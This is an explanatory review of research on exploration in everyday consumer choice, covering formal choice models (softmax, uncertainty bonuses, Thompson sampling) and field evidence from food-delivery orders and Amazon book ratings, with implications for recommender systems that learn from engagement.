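# Exploration in real-world consumer choice and media consumption: field evidence and what it means for learning preferences from engagement

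## What exploration is and how it differs from noise and from liking

In the study of decision making, exploration means choosing an option at least partly to learn about it, while exploitation means choosing the option one currently expects to be best. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied this trade-off mostly in short laboratory games, but people face it whenever they pick a restaurant, a song or a book. Companies now hold records of millions of such picks, and recommender systems, the software that decides which items a platform shows to whom, learn from them. Many of these systems treat an order, a click or a play as a sign that the person prefers the item, an inference economists call revealed preference. If people sometimes choose an item to find out whether they like it, this inference can be wrong, and how often it is wrong depends on how much of everyday choice is exploration.

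A customer opens a food-delivery app and orders from a restaurant she has never tried. She may have expected the food to be better than her usual, perhaps because the ratings were high, which would be exploitation even though the restaurant is new to her. She may have been unsure how good the food would be and wanted to find out. She may have been bored with her usual order and happy with almost any change. She may have tapped the wrong listing. Or the app may have ranked the restaurant first, and she never scrolled far enough to compare it with others. Several of these explanations can be true of the same order, but only the wish to find out makes it exploration. None of them shows that she liked the meal, because she ordered before she tasted it.

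### The bandit problem

Theories of exploration usually start from the multi-armed bandit problem. A player faces several slot machines, each paying random amounts around an average she does not know. She plays one machine at a time, sees only what that machine pays, and wants the largest total. Each play gives her a payout and some information, and the machine with the best record so far may not be the one she would learn the most from. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, note that computing the best sequence of plays is intractable in most cases.

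One simplified version does have an exact solution, which the physicist Richard Feynman worked out in the 1970s. *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies* (Christian, Russek and Griffiths, 2026) reconstructs his solution from his notes. A visitor will eat out in a city for a fixed number of nights. Restaurant quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one visit reveals a restaurant's exact quality. With $n$ nights left, the visitor should keep trying new places until she has found one better than $\sqrt{n}/(\sqrt{n}+1)$, and then return to it every night. The threshold falls from 0.84 with 28 nights left to 0.5 on the last night, because a good find is worth more when there are more nights left to return to it. When Christian and colleagues gave the problem to 2,520 people, participants' thresholds also fell as the nights ran out, but in a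 straight line rather than along Feynman's curve, and participants explored more on the first few nights than the line predicts. A single meal at a real restaurant is only a noisy sample of its quality, so uncertainty shrinks gradually, as in the bandit problem.

### Three choice rules

Since nobody can compute the optimum in the general case, researchers describe behaviour with simpler rules. The plainest is softmax choice on expected value, also called Boltzmann choice:

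$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(m_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(m_j/\tau)}$$

$P(i)$ is the probability that the person chooses option $i$, $m_i$ is the value she expects from it, and the denominator sums over all the options $j$ available to her. The temperature $\tau$ sets how random her choices are. When $\tau$ is near zero, she almost always chooses the option with the highest expected value, and when it is very large, she chooses almost evenly among all the options.

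The second rule adds an uncertainty bonus. Before applying softmax, one replaces each $m_i$ with

$$Q_i = m_i + \beta s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the person's belief about the option's value, in other words how unsure she is, and $\beta$ is the weight she gives to being unsure. This is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, so called because $Q_i$ lies near the top of the range in which the true value plausibly falls. Exploration of this kind is directed: it favours the options whose value is most uncertain.

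Suppose that on a ten-point scale a customer expects 7 from her favourite restaurant, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 6 from a new one, with a standard deviation of 2. With $\tau=1$ and $\beta=0$, she orders from the new place 27 percent of the time. Raising $\beta$ to 1 makes the scores 7.5 and 8, and the new place gets 62 percent of her orders. Now suppose that a few meals there are exactly as good as she expected, so her estimate of its quality stays at 6 and the standard deviation falls to 0.5. The scores are then 7.5 and 6.5, and the new place's share drops back to 27 percent.

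Thompson sampling, the third rule, works by drawing lots. For each option the person draws one value at random from her belief about it, and then takes the option with the highest draw. Where she is sure, the draws hardly vary and she nearly always picks the same thing. Where she is unsure, they scatter and so do her choices. With two options and bell-shaped beliefs, the probability of choosing the first is

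$$P(1)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The option with the higher expected value is always the likelier choice, and more uncertainty only brings the odds closer to even. This is random exploration, variability that helps a person learn without favouring any particular uncertain option. The neat separation holds only for two options, as *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* points out. Take ten familiar restaurants worth 7.1 each, with almost no uncertainty, and an unfamiliar one with an expected value of 7.0 and a standard deviation of 1. Thompson sampling gives the unfamiliar one about 46 percent of the orders and each of the others about 5 percent. With hundreds of restaurants on a screen, then, Thompson sampling can look a good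 deal like an uncertainty bonus.

Both differ from decision noise, which is variability that comes from error and does not serve learning. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras (2018), in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, use the term "random exploration" only for randomness that rises with a person's total uncertainty, and treat the overall level of randomness as something else. A fitted temperature $\tau$ reflects whatever the rest of the model leaves out, including slips and distractions, so a high $\tau$ alone is not evidence of exploration.

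### Valuing an option nobody has tried yet

All three rules need an expected value for every option, and two of them also need a standard deviation. A slot-machine player can get these from her own record with each machine. A customer choosing among restaurants she has never visited has no such record, and has to generalise from similar ones. The usual model of how she does so is Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that treats value as a smooth function of an option's features. Its main ingredient is a measure of similarity, the kernel:

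$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\lambda^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the features of two options (cuisine and price, say), $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets how far experience carries. The similarity is 1 for identical options and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. For an untried option $x_*$, the expected value and the variance are

$$m(x_*)=\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

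$$s^2(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

The vector $\mathbf{y}$ holds the rewards of past choices, measured as departures from what the person would expect of an option she knew nothing about. The vector $\mathbf{k}_*$ holds the similarity of the untried option to each past choice, and the matrix $K$ holds the similarities of the past choices to one another. $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in a single experience, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The expected value is a weighted sum of past rewards in which similar experiences count for more, and the inverse matrix stops near-duplicates from counting twice. The variance starts at its full prior level and falls with every relevant experience, but stays at that level for options unlike anything the person has tried. The second formula does not include the rewards $\mathbf{y}$, so a bad meal reduces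 uncertainty as much as a good one.

Suppose the customer has had only one meal, which was 2 points better than average, and the noise variance is 0.25. A very similar restaurant (similarity 0.9) then has an expected value of 1.44 and a standard deviation of 0.59, while a very different one (similarity 0.1) has an expected value of 0.16 and a standard deviation of nearly 1. If the meal was instead 2 points worse than average, the expected values change sign and the standard deviations stay the same. So the customer should choose a similar restaurant after a good meal and a different kind after a bad one. She should do this even if $\beta$ is zero, so the pattern is evidence of generalisation but not, by itself, of exploration.

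People seem to generalise in roughly this way. In *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2020) had 129 participants search for rewards among 64 options. In one task the options were squares on a grid, and in the other they were striped patches that differed in tilt and number of stripes. The Gaussian process model best explained choices in both tasks, with similar amounts of generalisation, but participants showed less directed and more random exploration with the patches. Cuisines and literary genres are arguably more like the patches than the grid, so directed exploration may be weaker in shops and apps than grid experiments suggest.

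### Exploration signatures

An exploration signature is a pattern in choice data that uncertainty-driven exploration predicts. The cleanest signatures come from a laboratory design in which some slot machines are "safe", always paying the same amount, and others are "risky". In *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020) explain how different strategies affect the curve relating the probability of choosing an option to its advantage in expected value. An uncertainty bonus shifts the whole curve towards the risky machine. Thompson sampling flattens the curve without shifting it when both machines are risky. Softmax on expected value neither shifts nor flattens the curve. The table extends this reasoning to records of everyday choices.

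| Pattern in the choices | Softmax on expected value | Softmax with uncertainty bonus | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At equal expected value, people favour the option they know less about | No | Yes | Not with two options; possible with many |
| Choices follow expected value less closely when every option is unfamiliar | No | No | Yes |
| People choose a new option less often once it has proved exactly as good as expected | No | Yes | Yes, if they expect more from their favourite |
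| First tries become rarer as experience grows | Yes, once people have found something good | Yes | Yes |
| First tries go to options that resemble past successes | Yes, if people generalise | Yes, unless the bonus outweighs the resemblance | Yes, if people generalise |

Only the first three rows distinguish between the rules. The patterns in the last two are easier to find in an order log, but a person who never explores on purpose would produce them too. Researchers usually test the first row in a log by checking whether customers favour a restaurant with few or conflicting ratings over one with the same average rating but less uncertainty.

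A further prediction is that people explore more when they have more choices ahead of them, so a new resident should try more places than a visitor who leaves tomorrow. None of the three rules includes the number of remaining choices, so $\beta$ or $\tau$ has to grow with that number to fit this pattern. Another prediction is that people try more new places where the typical place is good, because an untried one is then more likely to be good. In *Exploration in the wild*, Schulz, Bhui and colleagues (2018) looked for this last pattern, an uncertainty bonus and generalisation in orders from the delivery company Deliveroo.

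In principle, the rival explanations predict different choices. A bored customer should be as likely to return to an old favourite they haven't ordered from recently as to try a new restaurant, and accidental taps should be unrelated to $s$. If ranking drives choices, customers should favour whatever the app lists at the top. Attraction to novelty itself is harder to distinguish from attraction to uncertainty, because untried options are usually also uncertain. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* treats novelty as a separate source of exploration, with its own bonus, alongside UCB and Thompson sampling.

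### What laboratory experiments show

Experiments now support a mixture of directed and random exploration. Tomov and colleagues found that a hybrid of UCB and Thompson sampling fitted the choices of 31 people better than either rule alone, and that both rules beat softmax on expected value. The flattening of the curve was weak in that small sample, but Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras found it clearly in 116 people. It is harder to tell how much of the remaining variability is truly random. Wang and Wilson gave 65 students the same choice between two slot machines twice, several minutes apart, without telling them it was a repeat. Variability caused by the display should recur the second time, unlike pure randomness. They estimated that the display accounted for at least 14 percent of the variability (interval 5 to 29 percent), which leaves up to 86 percent that may be random. Both the display-driven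 and the possibly random variability grew when participants had more choices ahead. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to account for the extra variability by fitting flexible neural networks to the choices of 1,392 participants. The networks predicted behaviour better than the traditional model, but choices with a long horizon were still less predictable than choices with a short one.

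The uncertainty bonus has limits. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy (2026) asked 194 people to learn about decks of cards on four tables and paid them only for a test at the end, so they had no reason to exploit along the way. Participants mostly chose the table they were less sure about. But when they were very unsure about both tables on offer, which happened on about 22 percent of trials, they tended to choose the one they knew better. The people who approached uncertainty most, and who learned best, also tended to do this, so it was not simply confusion. Abir and colleagues suggest that it saves mental effort. No fixed positive $\beta$ can reproduce this reversal. If it carries over to consumption, a newcomer to a city may keep to the one chain she recognises just when UCB would favour trying everything. A log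 of her first weeks would then show little exploration, even if she explores readily later on.

### What field data add and what they lack

Participants in Wang and Wilson's experiment chose between two machines for points and finished in 23 minutes on average. A delivery customer pays for a meal she will eat, chooses among dozens or hundreds of restaurants, and may leave years of order records. The restaurant game of Christian and colleagues involved no travel, spending on meals or dining companions, and they list satiety, novelty and social influence among the factors it omits. Field data reflect all of these factors, so they can test whether exploration matters outside the laboratory, but the same factors make exploration much harder to isolate.

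Order logs lack the choice set, the options that the person actually saw or considered. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, an analysis of Deliveroo orders, had to construct it from all restaurants of one cuisine in one city, such as Mexican food in Coventry. A customer may have seen four of those alongside six pizzerias. The logs also lack rewards. An experimenter sets every payout and can work out what a participant ought to believe after each one, but a delivery company does not observe how much a customer enjoyed her meal and has at most a rating. The log also may not show what she knew about the restaurant beforehand. Her first recorded order may not be her first try, because she could have eaten there in person or had its takeaway at a friend's house.

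Researchers cannot put the same customer in front of the same screen twice with the same history and appetite. Wang and Wilson give the example of a diner who skips her preferred restaurant because she has seen a former partner walk into it. Her switch has a definite cause, but a researcher who has only the record of where she ate would attribute it to chance.

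## Food-delivery orders: the Deliveroo study

Schulz and colleagues analysed 1,613,967 orders that 195,333 Deliveroo customers placed in February and March 2018. They concluded that people explore restaurants in some of the ways that theories of exploration predict. They posted a first version in December 2018 and published the study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2019. Two of the six authors, Bastien Brier and Michael Todd, worked in Deliveroo's data science team.

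The study reports that customers favour restaurants whose quality is more uncertain, explore more or less depending on the average quality of restaurants in their city, and use restaurants' features to choose promising new ones. Only the first finding bears directly on whether people explore on purpose, because customers who never did so could still show the other two patterns.

The records include each restaurant's cuisine, price, average star rating and number of ratings, the delivery time, and the rating the customer gave afterwards. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, which reused the orders to study how people value a restaurant relative to its competitors, reports 30,552 restaurants of 180 cuisine types in 197 cities. The average customer ordered about eight times, or roughly once a week, and the average city had about 155 restaurants. Because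 there are many customers but few orders from each, most of the evidence has to come from pooling people with different tastes and habits. The dataset is also so large that, if the orders were independent, a difference of 0.2 percentage points between two halves of it would be statistically significant by the usual test. The size of an effect and its other possible causes therefore matter more than its statistical significance.

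### When a restaurant is new to the log but not to the customer

The log covers only two months and does not include what customers ordered in January. A restaurant that appears for the first time in a customer's record may therefore be one she has used for years. Each customer's first order in the log also looks like a first try, and with 195,333 customers, these orders make up 12 percent of the total.

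The error inflates the count of first tries and can also make exploration appear to decline with experience. Imagine a customer who has five favourite restaurants, picks one of them at random each time and never tries anything else. The chance that her $n$th order in the log goes to a restaurant not yet in her record is $(4/5)^{n-1}$, which is 100 percent for the first order, 41 percent for the fifth and 21 percent for the eighth. Her first eight orders would contain about four apparent first tries, all of them false, and these would become rarer as she placed more orders. Schulz and colleagues examined how exploration and satisfaction change as customers place more orders, but in a short window both can change without any learning. Satisfaction can appear to rise because customers who dislike their first few meals stop ordering, so the later orders come from happier customers. Following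 the same customers over time removes the effect of these dropouts but not the false first tries.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Recommender for Its Purpose*, measured repeat orders on other delivery platforms, using data from Delivery Hero in Stockholm and Singapore and from Meituan in Beijing. They kept customers with at least ten orders in the Delivery Hero data and at least five in the Meituan data, and counted an order as a repeat if the customer had already ordered from the same restaurant within the dataset.

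| City | Length of record | Customers | Orders | Repeats, all orders | Repeats at the 15th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | Three months | 7,900 | 128,329 | 56.5% | 68.6% |
| Singapore | Three months | 46,129 | 791,088 | 42.3% | 55.1% |
| Beijing | One month | 76,118 | 839,011 | 38.0% | 56.8% |

Beijing has the lowest share of repeats overall, but by the fifteenth order its share is slightly higher than Singapore's. Much of the overall gap may therefore come from Beijing's shorter record, although customers who order fifteen times in a month are not typical. Li and colleagues call every order that is not a repeat "exploration", which is a much broader meaning than the word has in studies of decision making.

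The Caterer's *How to build loyalty for your restaurants delivery business* cites a Deliveroo report in which 70 percent of delivery orders go to restaurants the customer has ordered from before. That leaves 30 percent for first orders, compared with 43 to 62 percent in the three cities above. A lower figure would be expected if short records miss earlier orders and count repeat orders as first ones, since a company can look further back than a researcher with an extract. However, the populations differ, and a trade article about customer loyalty is not a careful measurement.

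Researchers can reduce the problem in several ways. In *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms*, Aziz, Li and Telang studied 16 weeks of orders from a delivery platform in a large Asian city. They used the first four full weeks only to build a history for each customer, and counted first tries only after that. They also compared changes between two groups of customers, so a similar overcount in both would largely cancel out. Researchers can also study only customers who opened their accounts during the study window. None of these methods detects earlier meals that customers got outside the app.

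The effect of false first tries on the Deliveroo result depends on how uncertainty is measured. If the measure comes from public ratings, they probably weaken the finding, since old favourites are more often well-known places with many ratings. If it comes from the customer's own recorded history, they strengthen the finding. A model without data on her earlier orders treats a trusted favourite as uncertain, so it may account for her choice with a larger uncertainty bonus.

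### The pull of uncertain restaurants

Schulz and colleagues found that customers favored restaurants whose quality was harder to judge than that of the alternatives (higher relative uncertainty). Softmax choice based on expected value alone does not predict this preference, so the preference is the study's strongest evidence for deliberate exploration. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the uncertainty measure captures what customers were unsure about.

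The number of ratings is an obvious candidate. In undated guidance for restaurants, Deliveroo says the app starts to show a rating once a restaurant has 10 rated orders, and that this rating is the average of the last 400. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the standard error of the average is 0.32 stars with 10 ratings, 0.10 with 100 and 0.05 with 400. Under these rules, further ratings add no precision, so the number of ratings indicates how precise the average is only up to 400.

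All of this concerns the average customer's opinion, however. Someone who knows that a ramen bar averages 4.5 stars may still not know whether she likes ramen, and a first order would help her find out. The spread of a restaurant's ratings comes closer to measuring that uncertainty, but a wide spread has two possible causes. Customers' tastes may differ, in which case a newcomer will learn whether she likes the food in a meal or two. Or the kitchen may be inconsistent, and she could still be unable to predict her next meal after eating there for a year. An uncertainty bonus makes sense only where there is something to learn. Deliveroo's guidance also mentions only an average rating in the restaurant list, so a customer scrolling through it would not see the spread directly.

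The number of ratings affects how much customers expect to like a restaurant, as well as how uncertain they are about it. In the laboratory part of *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, 62 people looked at real restaurant listings and said how satisfied they expected to be. At the same star rating and price, they expected to be more satisfied with restaurants that had more reviews. This should push customers away from sparsely rated restaurants, so a preference for such places at equal star ratings would be more striking. But restaurants with few ratings are often new, and opening discounts or novelty could attract customers who aren't trying to learn about them. A convincing test would compare restaurants of the same age, price and position in the list.

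### What happened when ratings became less informative

If customers' choices include an uncertainty bonus, making customers less sure about restaurants should lead them to try more restaurants. Aziz and colleagues tested something close to this. The platform had found that almost three quarters of the restaurants in one neighbourhood had raw ratings between 4.1 and 4.3, so it had lowered the displayed ratings and spread them out to help customers tell restaurants apart. In April 2017 the researchers reversed this adjustment for 48 restaurants in a fairly isolated neighbourhood and left it in place in the rest of the city. This raised the neighbourhood's average displayed rating from 3.45 to 4.16 stars, cut the variance across restaurants by 55 percent, and reduced the number of distinct scores from 12 to 8.

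Aziz and colleagues then compared the change in this neighbourhood with the change elsewhere. In their model, the expected number of first tries by customer $i$ in week $t$ is

$$\mu_i \exp(\delta D_{it} + \tau_t)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the customer's usual level, $\tau_t$ captures whatever affected the whole city that week, and $D_{it}$ is 1 for customers in the neighbourhood after the change and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\delta$ is the effect of the change. They ran the same analysis for the total number of orders. Customers who saw the higher, more uniform ratings ordered more often but tried fewer new restaurants, and sales shifted towards places that were already popular.

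This seems to contradict the Deliveroo result. Aziz and colleagues argue that vaguer ratings make a first order riskier but also more valuable as a source of information, and they conclude that the risk had the larger effect. But first orders could also fall among customers who don't mind risk, because vague ratings make it harder to spot an excellent restaurant they haven't tried.

Suppose the quality of untried restaurants varies around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and that ratings account for a share $\rho$ of this variance. The customer's expected values then have a standard deviation of $\sigma_0\sqrt{\rho}$ across restaurants, and she remains unsure about each one by $s=\sigma_0\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With bell-shaped distributions, the highest score among $N$ untried restaurants, including an uncertainty bonus with weight $\beta$, is on average

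$$\mu + \sigma_0\left(c_N\sqrt{\rho} + \beta\sqrt{1-\rho}\right)$$

Here $c_N$ is the number of standard deviations by which the largest of $N$ random draws typically exceeds the mean, about 2.25 for 50 restaurants. If $\rho$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the term in brackets drops from 2.01 to 1.59 without an uncertainty bonus, and from 2.46 to 2.30 with $\beta=1$. It rises only if $\beta$ is above roughly 1.6. The customer's estimate of her regular restaurant does not change, because she bases it on her own meals. She will therefore try fewer new places even if she likes uncertainty, as long as $\beta$ is below that threshold.

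So the experiment does not refute an uncertainty bonus, but it roughly limits how strong one could be. It also suggests that many first orders are exploitation, in that people order from an unfamiliar restaurant because its rating stands out, and do so less when no rating does. The fall in first orders is more notable because the higher average should have made untried restaurants more attractive. The researchers treated a single neighbourhood, chosen for its isolation rather than at random, though first orders there had followed the same trend as elsewhere before the change.

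Abir and colleagues observed that people tend to retreat to the more familiar option when they are very unsure about both. This tendency could also reconcile the two studies. Uniform ratings increase uncertainty about every untried restaurant at once, while the Deliveroo comparison concerns restaurants that are more uncertain than others nearby. People could prefer the less familiar of two restaurants and still fall back on a regular one when the whole list is hard to judge. Nobody has yet tested this on a delivery platform by varying the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

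### Differences between cities

Schulz and colleagues also found that customers adjust their exploration to the quality of restaurants in their city. A higher average makes untried restaurants more attractive only if the customer's favourite does not improve by the same amount. If every restaurant were half a star better, the gap between a customer's favourite and an untried restaurant would stay the same, and under the rules described earlier her choices would not change.

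On a five-star scale, the gap between a customer's favourite restaurant and an average one tends to shrink as the average rises, because the best restaurants have little room to improve. Suppose the average restaurant deserves 3.8 stars and the favourite 4.6 in one city, while the figures are 4.4 and 4.8 in another. If customers choose between their favourite and an average restaurant they have not tried, using softmax with a temperature of 0.5, the untried restaurant gets 17 percent of orders in the first city and 31 percent in the second. This difference arises without an uncertainty bonus, as long as customers have a sense of what restaurants in their city are usually like. The pattern therefore supports the view that people form expectations about places they have not tried, but it does not show whether they seek information.

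Cities with better restaurants may also have more of them. Someone who picks at random will order from the same restaurant again far less often with 500 options than with 20, so a comparison between cities has to account for the number of restaurants. Differences in income, the number of newcomers and how long the app has been available could also matter. The comparison covers 197 cities, so it has far fewer data points than the 1.6 million orders in the data.

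In the Deliveroo data, exploration also turned out better in cities where restaurants' features, such as price and average rating, were better predictors of quality. By the formula above, if features explain 10 percent of the variance in quality and restaurants differ by a standard deviation of 0.4 stars, the most promising of 50 untried restaurants should be about 0.28 stars better than average. If features explain 40 percent, the advantage is about 0.57 stars. Customers benefit only if they take the features into account, so the finding fits well with generalisation, but it fits equally well with always ordering from the restaurant with the highest expected value. The platform could also account for part of it, if the app sorts restaurants by features that are more reliable in some cities than in others.

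### Generalisation and the model comparison

Schulz and colleagues also examined how customers respond to a bad order. A customer who generalises should then avoid similar restaurants as well as the one that disappointed her. If she leaves a restaurant after a bad meal, she may be exploring if she tries somewhere new, but not if she moves to another of her favourites. Ratings are also an imperfect measure of the food. Deliveroo advises restaurants that want better ratings on preparation times, complete orders and packaging that keeps food hot. A customer who gives a low rating because her noodles arrived cold has learned little about whether she likes the recipe.

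Schulz and colleagues used computational models to examine exploration and generalisation together. In the model they favour, customers estimate the value of untried restaurants from their features and add a bonus for uncertainty. Showing that both parts are necessary takes at least four models: one that learns about each restaurant separately and ignores uncertainty, one that learns separately and adds a bonus, one that generalises without a bonus, and one that generalises and adds a bonus.

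The models that learn about each restaurant separately assign every untried restaurant the same expected value and uncertainty, so they can predict that a customer will try a new restaurant but not which one. A Gaussian process can distinguish untried restaurants by their features. In the earlier example, a customer who has had a single good meal prefers a very similar restaurant to a very different one until $\beta$ exceeds about 3.2, when the different restaurant's greater uncertainty outweighs its lower expected value. After a bad meal, she prefers the different restaurant whatever the bonus. Orders that follow good meals are therefore especially useful for estimating $\beta$, because the more often satisfied customers try something unlike what they just enjoyed, the larger the bonus must be to explain their choices.

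Fitting such a model to orders takes several steps. The researcher feeds in a customer's orders one at a time, updates the model's estimates after each, and computes the probability of her next choice. This requires at least one alternative that she could have chosen instead. The researcher has to construct this alternative, and an invented one can bias the results. The fit depends on how much probability the model gave to the orders that customers actually placed. A common score is

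$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \ln P_t}{\sum_t \ln P_t^{\text{chance}}}$$

where $P_t$ is the probability that the model assigned to order $t$ and $P_t^{\text{chance}}$ is the probability under random choice. A model no better than chance scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. With a single alternative per order, a model that gave every actual choice a probability of 60 percent would score 0.26. Because a model with a bonus has an extra parameter, it can always fit the orders used to estimate it at least as well as the same model without one. The fair comparison uses orders that played no part in the estimation.

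This kind of comparison ranks only the models the researcher includes, and two other explanations would be hard to distinguish from the winning model. One is boredom. In the Gaussian process model, the most uncertain restaurants are those least like the ones a customer has already used. If she had Thai food twice this week and wants anything but Thai tonight, her choice looks like a preference for uncertainty. But boredom with Thai food wears off in a week or two, while she mostly retains what she has learned about Thai restaurants. A model that included the time since she last ate each cuisine could therefore separate the two explanations, although a customer with only eight orders provides few chances to do so.

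The other explanation is the app itself. According to Deliveroo's *Partner Ranking Policy*, the app ranks restaurants mainly by how likely the customer is to order from them, and the algorithm learns from her preferences and past purchases. Deliveroo's *Ranking and referencing our partners* also describes an "Order again" row of restaurants that she has used recently. These policies are later than the orders that Schulz and colleagues analysed, and the app may have worked differently in early 2018. But if it already ranked restaurants by predicted demand, it could have produced some of the same patterns. For example, if the algorithm put another Thai restaurant at the top after a successful Thai order, a log of the customer's orders would look much the same as if she had generalised from the first order herself. A personalised ranking explains an attraction to uncertain restaurants less easily,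 since a system that promotes whatever a customer is likely to order will tend to favour familiar and popular places. It could still explain that attraction if the company gives new restaurants extra exposure.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence on how much a customer's own history guides her first order from a restaurant. For each order, they measured how closely the restaurant's similarity to her earlier choices matched the similarity between the situations (time, day and delivery address). The match was closer for repeat orders than for first ones. What other customers ordered in similar situations had more influence on first orders than on repeats. Recommendation systems were also considerably worse at predicting which new restaurant a customer would choose than which old one she would return to, partly because there are so many more new ones. Customers may therefore generalise only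 loosely from their own meals when they try a new restaurant, and popularity and circumstances may explain much of the rest of their choice. A change of address can be enough to prompt a first order. The platform that Aziz and colleagues studied shows only restaurants within five kilometres of the delivery location, so a customer who orders lunch at a new office may see none of her usual restaurants.

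## Book choices on Amazon and in a matching experiment

Researchers can study exploration in food delivery by separating a customer's first order from a restaurant from her repeat orders. Readers rarely buy the same book twice, so counting first tries would make every reader look like an explorer. In *Individual curiosity modulates exploration in sequential book selection*, Gong, Boorman and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how different each book was from the one before it.

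Gong and colleagues' study, published in PNAS Nexus in June 2026, uses 2,083,630 ratings that 35,478 readers left on Amazon and an experiment in which 250 people each chose 15 books from a grid of 225. They concluded that readers generalise from books they have enjoyed and are drawn to books whose value is uncertain, the same two mechanisms that Schulz and colleagues proposed for restaurant orders. The experiment supports the first conclusion well. The second depends on whether people who pick an unfamiliar kind of book want to find out how good it is or simply want something different, and these motives are hard to tell apart in either dataset.

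### Measuring the distance between two books

Gong and colleagues took each book's synopsis from Goodreads, a website where readers rate and review books, and ran it through a small language model. The model converts a text into a list of 384 numbers, known as an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each book becomes a point in a space with 384 dimensions, and the exploration distance is the straight-line distance between the points of two consecutive books. According to a page about the model, Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, it scales every embedding to length 1. The distance between two books $x$ and $x'$ then depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them:

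$$d=\lVert x-x'\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$$

Identical synopses are at distance 0, and synopses with nothing in common, whose vectors are at right angles, are about 1.41 apart. Consecutive books on Amazon were 1.170 apart on average, against 1.301 for random pairs. These distances correspond to cosines of roughly 0.32 and 0.15, so a reader's next book was usually only a little more like the last one than a random book was. Gong and colleagues got consistent results with cosine distance, but this is a weak check because both measures rank pairs of books in the same order when the vectors have equal length.

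To test whether the distances match what people perceive, the researchers asked 248 participants to judge how dissimilar the books were in pairs drawn from 22 of the titles. These judgments had a correlation of 0.54 with the computed distances, which is respectable but leaves about 70 percent of the variation unexplained. A synopsis covers plot and subject but gives little indication of how well the author writes. A reader who follows a favourite novelist from a war story to a family comedy has moved a long way by this measure, even if she is quite sure she will like the book.

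The gap between 1.170 and 1.301 mainly reflects readers' favourite subjects. A person who read only crime novels and picked among them at random would also score below 1.301. To show that one choice influences the next, researchers need a stricter baseline, such as each reader's own books in shuffled order.

### The Amazon reviews and the grid

The ratings come from a public collection that covers May 1996 to October 2018 and includes 51.3 million book reviews, according to Ni's *Amazon Review Data (2018)*. Gong and colleagues kept only readers with between 30 and 300 ratings, which left about 4 percent of those reviews. These readers are unusually active, averaging 59 ratings each, so they may choose books differently from occasional buyers.

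Each record gives the time of the review, but the reader may have bought or finished the book long before. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, warn against treating such records as sequences. Amazon's timestamps are accurate only to the day, and in the beauty-product reviews they examined, a third of the records shared a timestamp with another review by the same customer. When they removed the part of a recommender that models sequences, its accuracy on these reviews changed by less than 4 percent, compared with losses of 10 to 18 percent on shopping-session records. The order of Amazon reviews may therefore contain little information about what led a customer from one product to the next, although books could differ from beauty products.

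Gong and colleagues responded to this problem by dropping readers who had more than 10 percent of their records at the same timestamp. This removes people who review in large batches, but not someone who reviews last month's book after this week's. Errors in the order would usually weaken any effect of one book on the next, but they could also create a false one. For example, a fan who posts five-star reviews of a whole series in one evening will appear to have followed each well-liked book with a very similar one.

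The experiment avoids these problems. Gong and colleagues arranged 225 books in a 15 × 15 grid, with similar books near each other. Participants made 15 choices. Each time, they clicked on a cell, read a synopsis of about 150 words, and rated how much they enjoyed it from 1 to 9. The analysis covers 245 of the 250 participants, because five failed an attention check. Participants read synopses instead of books, so a bad choice wasted very little of their time. They also picked each cell before reading its synopsis, so their choices depended heavily on where earlier successes had been on the grid. The grid itself may also have encouraged directed exploration, which Wu and colleagues found to be stronger in their spatial task.

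### The same patterns at very different sizes

The table gives the main results as standardised coefficients. Each coefficient is the number of standard deviations the outcome changes when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

| Pattern | Amazon | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment by number of books already read | 0.052 | 0.107 |
| Distance to the next book by number already read | −0.009 | −0.195 |
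| Distance to the next book by rating of the last one | −0.040 | −0.335 |
| Distance to the next book by its number of ratings (log) | −0.053 | Ratings not shown |
| Distance to the next book by the variance of its ratings | 0.026 | Ratings not shown |

Where both datasets have a result, the effects have the same sign, but the Amazon effects are tiny. On Amazon, a rating one standard deviation higher goes with a next jump 0.04 standard deviations shorter, or about 0.006 compared with an average jump of 1.170. Judging roughly by the squared coefficients, the last rating explains around 0.2 percent of the variation in distance on Amazon and 11 percent in the experiment. With two million ratings, the Amazon effect is still 47 standard errors from zero.

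Gong and colleagues attribute the difference in size to the vast number of books on Amazon and the complexity of real choices. The experiment's design probably contributed too. A participant who had just enjoyed a synopsis could click on the neighbouring cell seconds later, and had little other information to guide the choice. An Amazon customer may choose her next book weeks later, because a friend recommended it or her book club picked it. The field result could therefore come from readers who generalise a good deal but choose mostly for other reasons, or from readers who hardly generalise at all.

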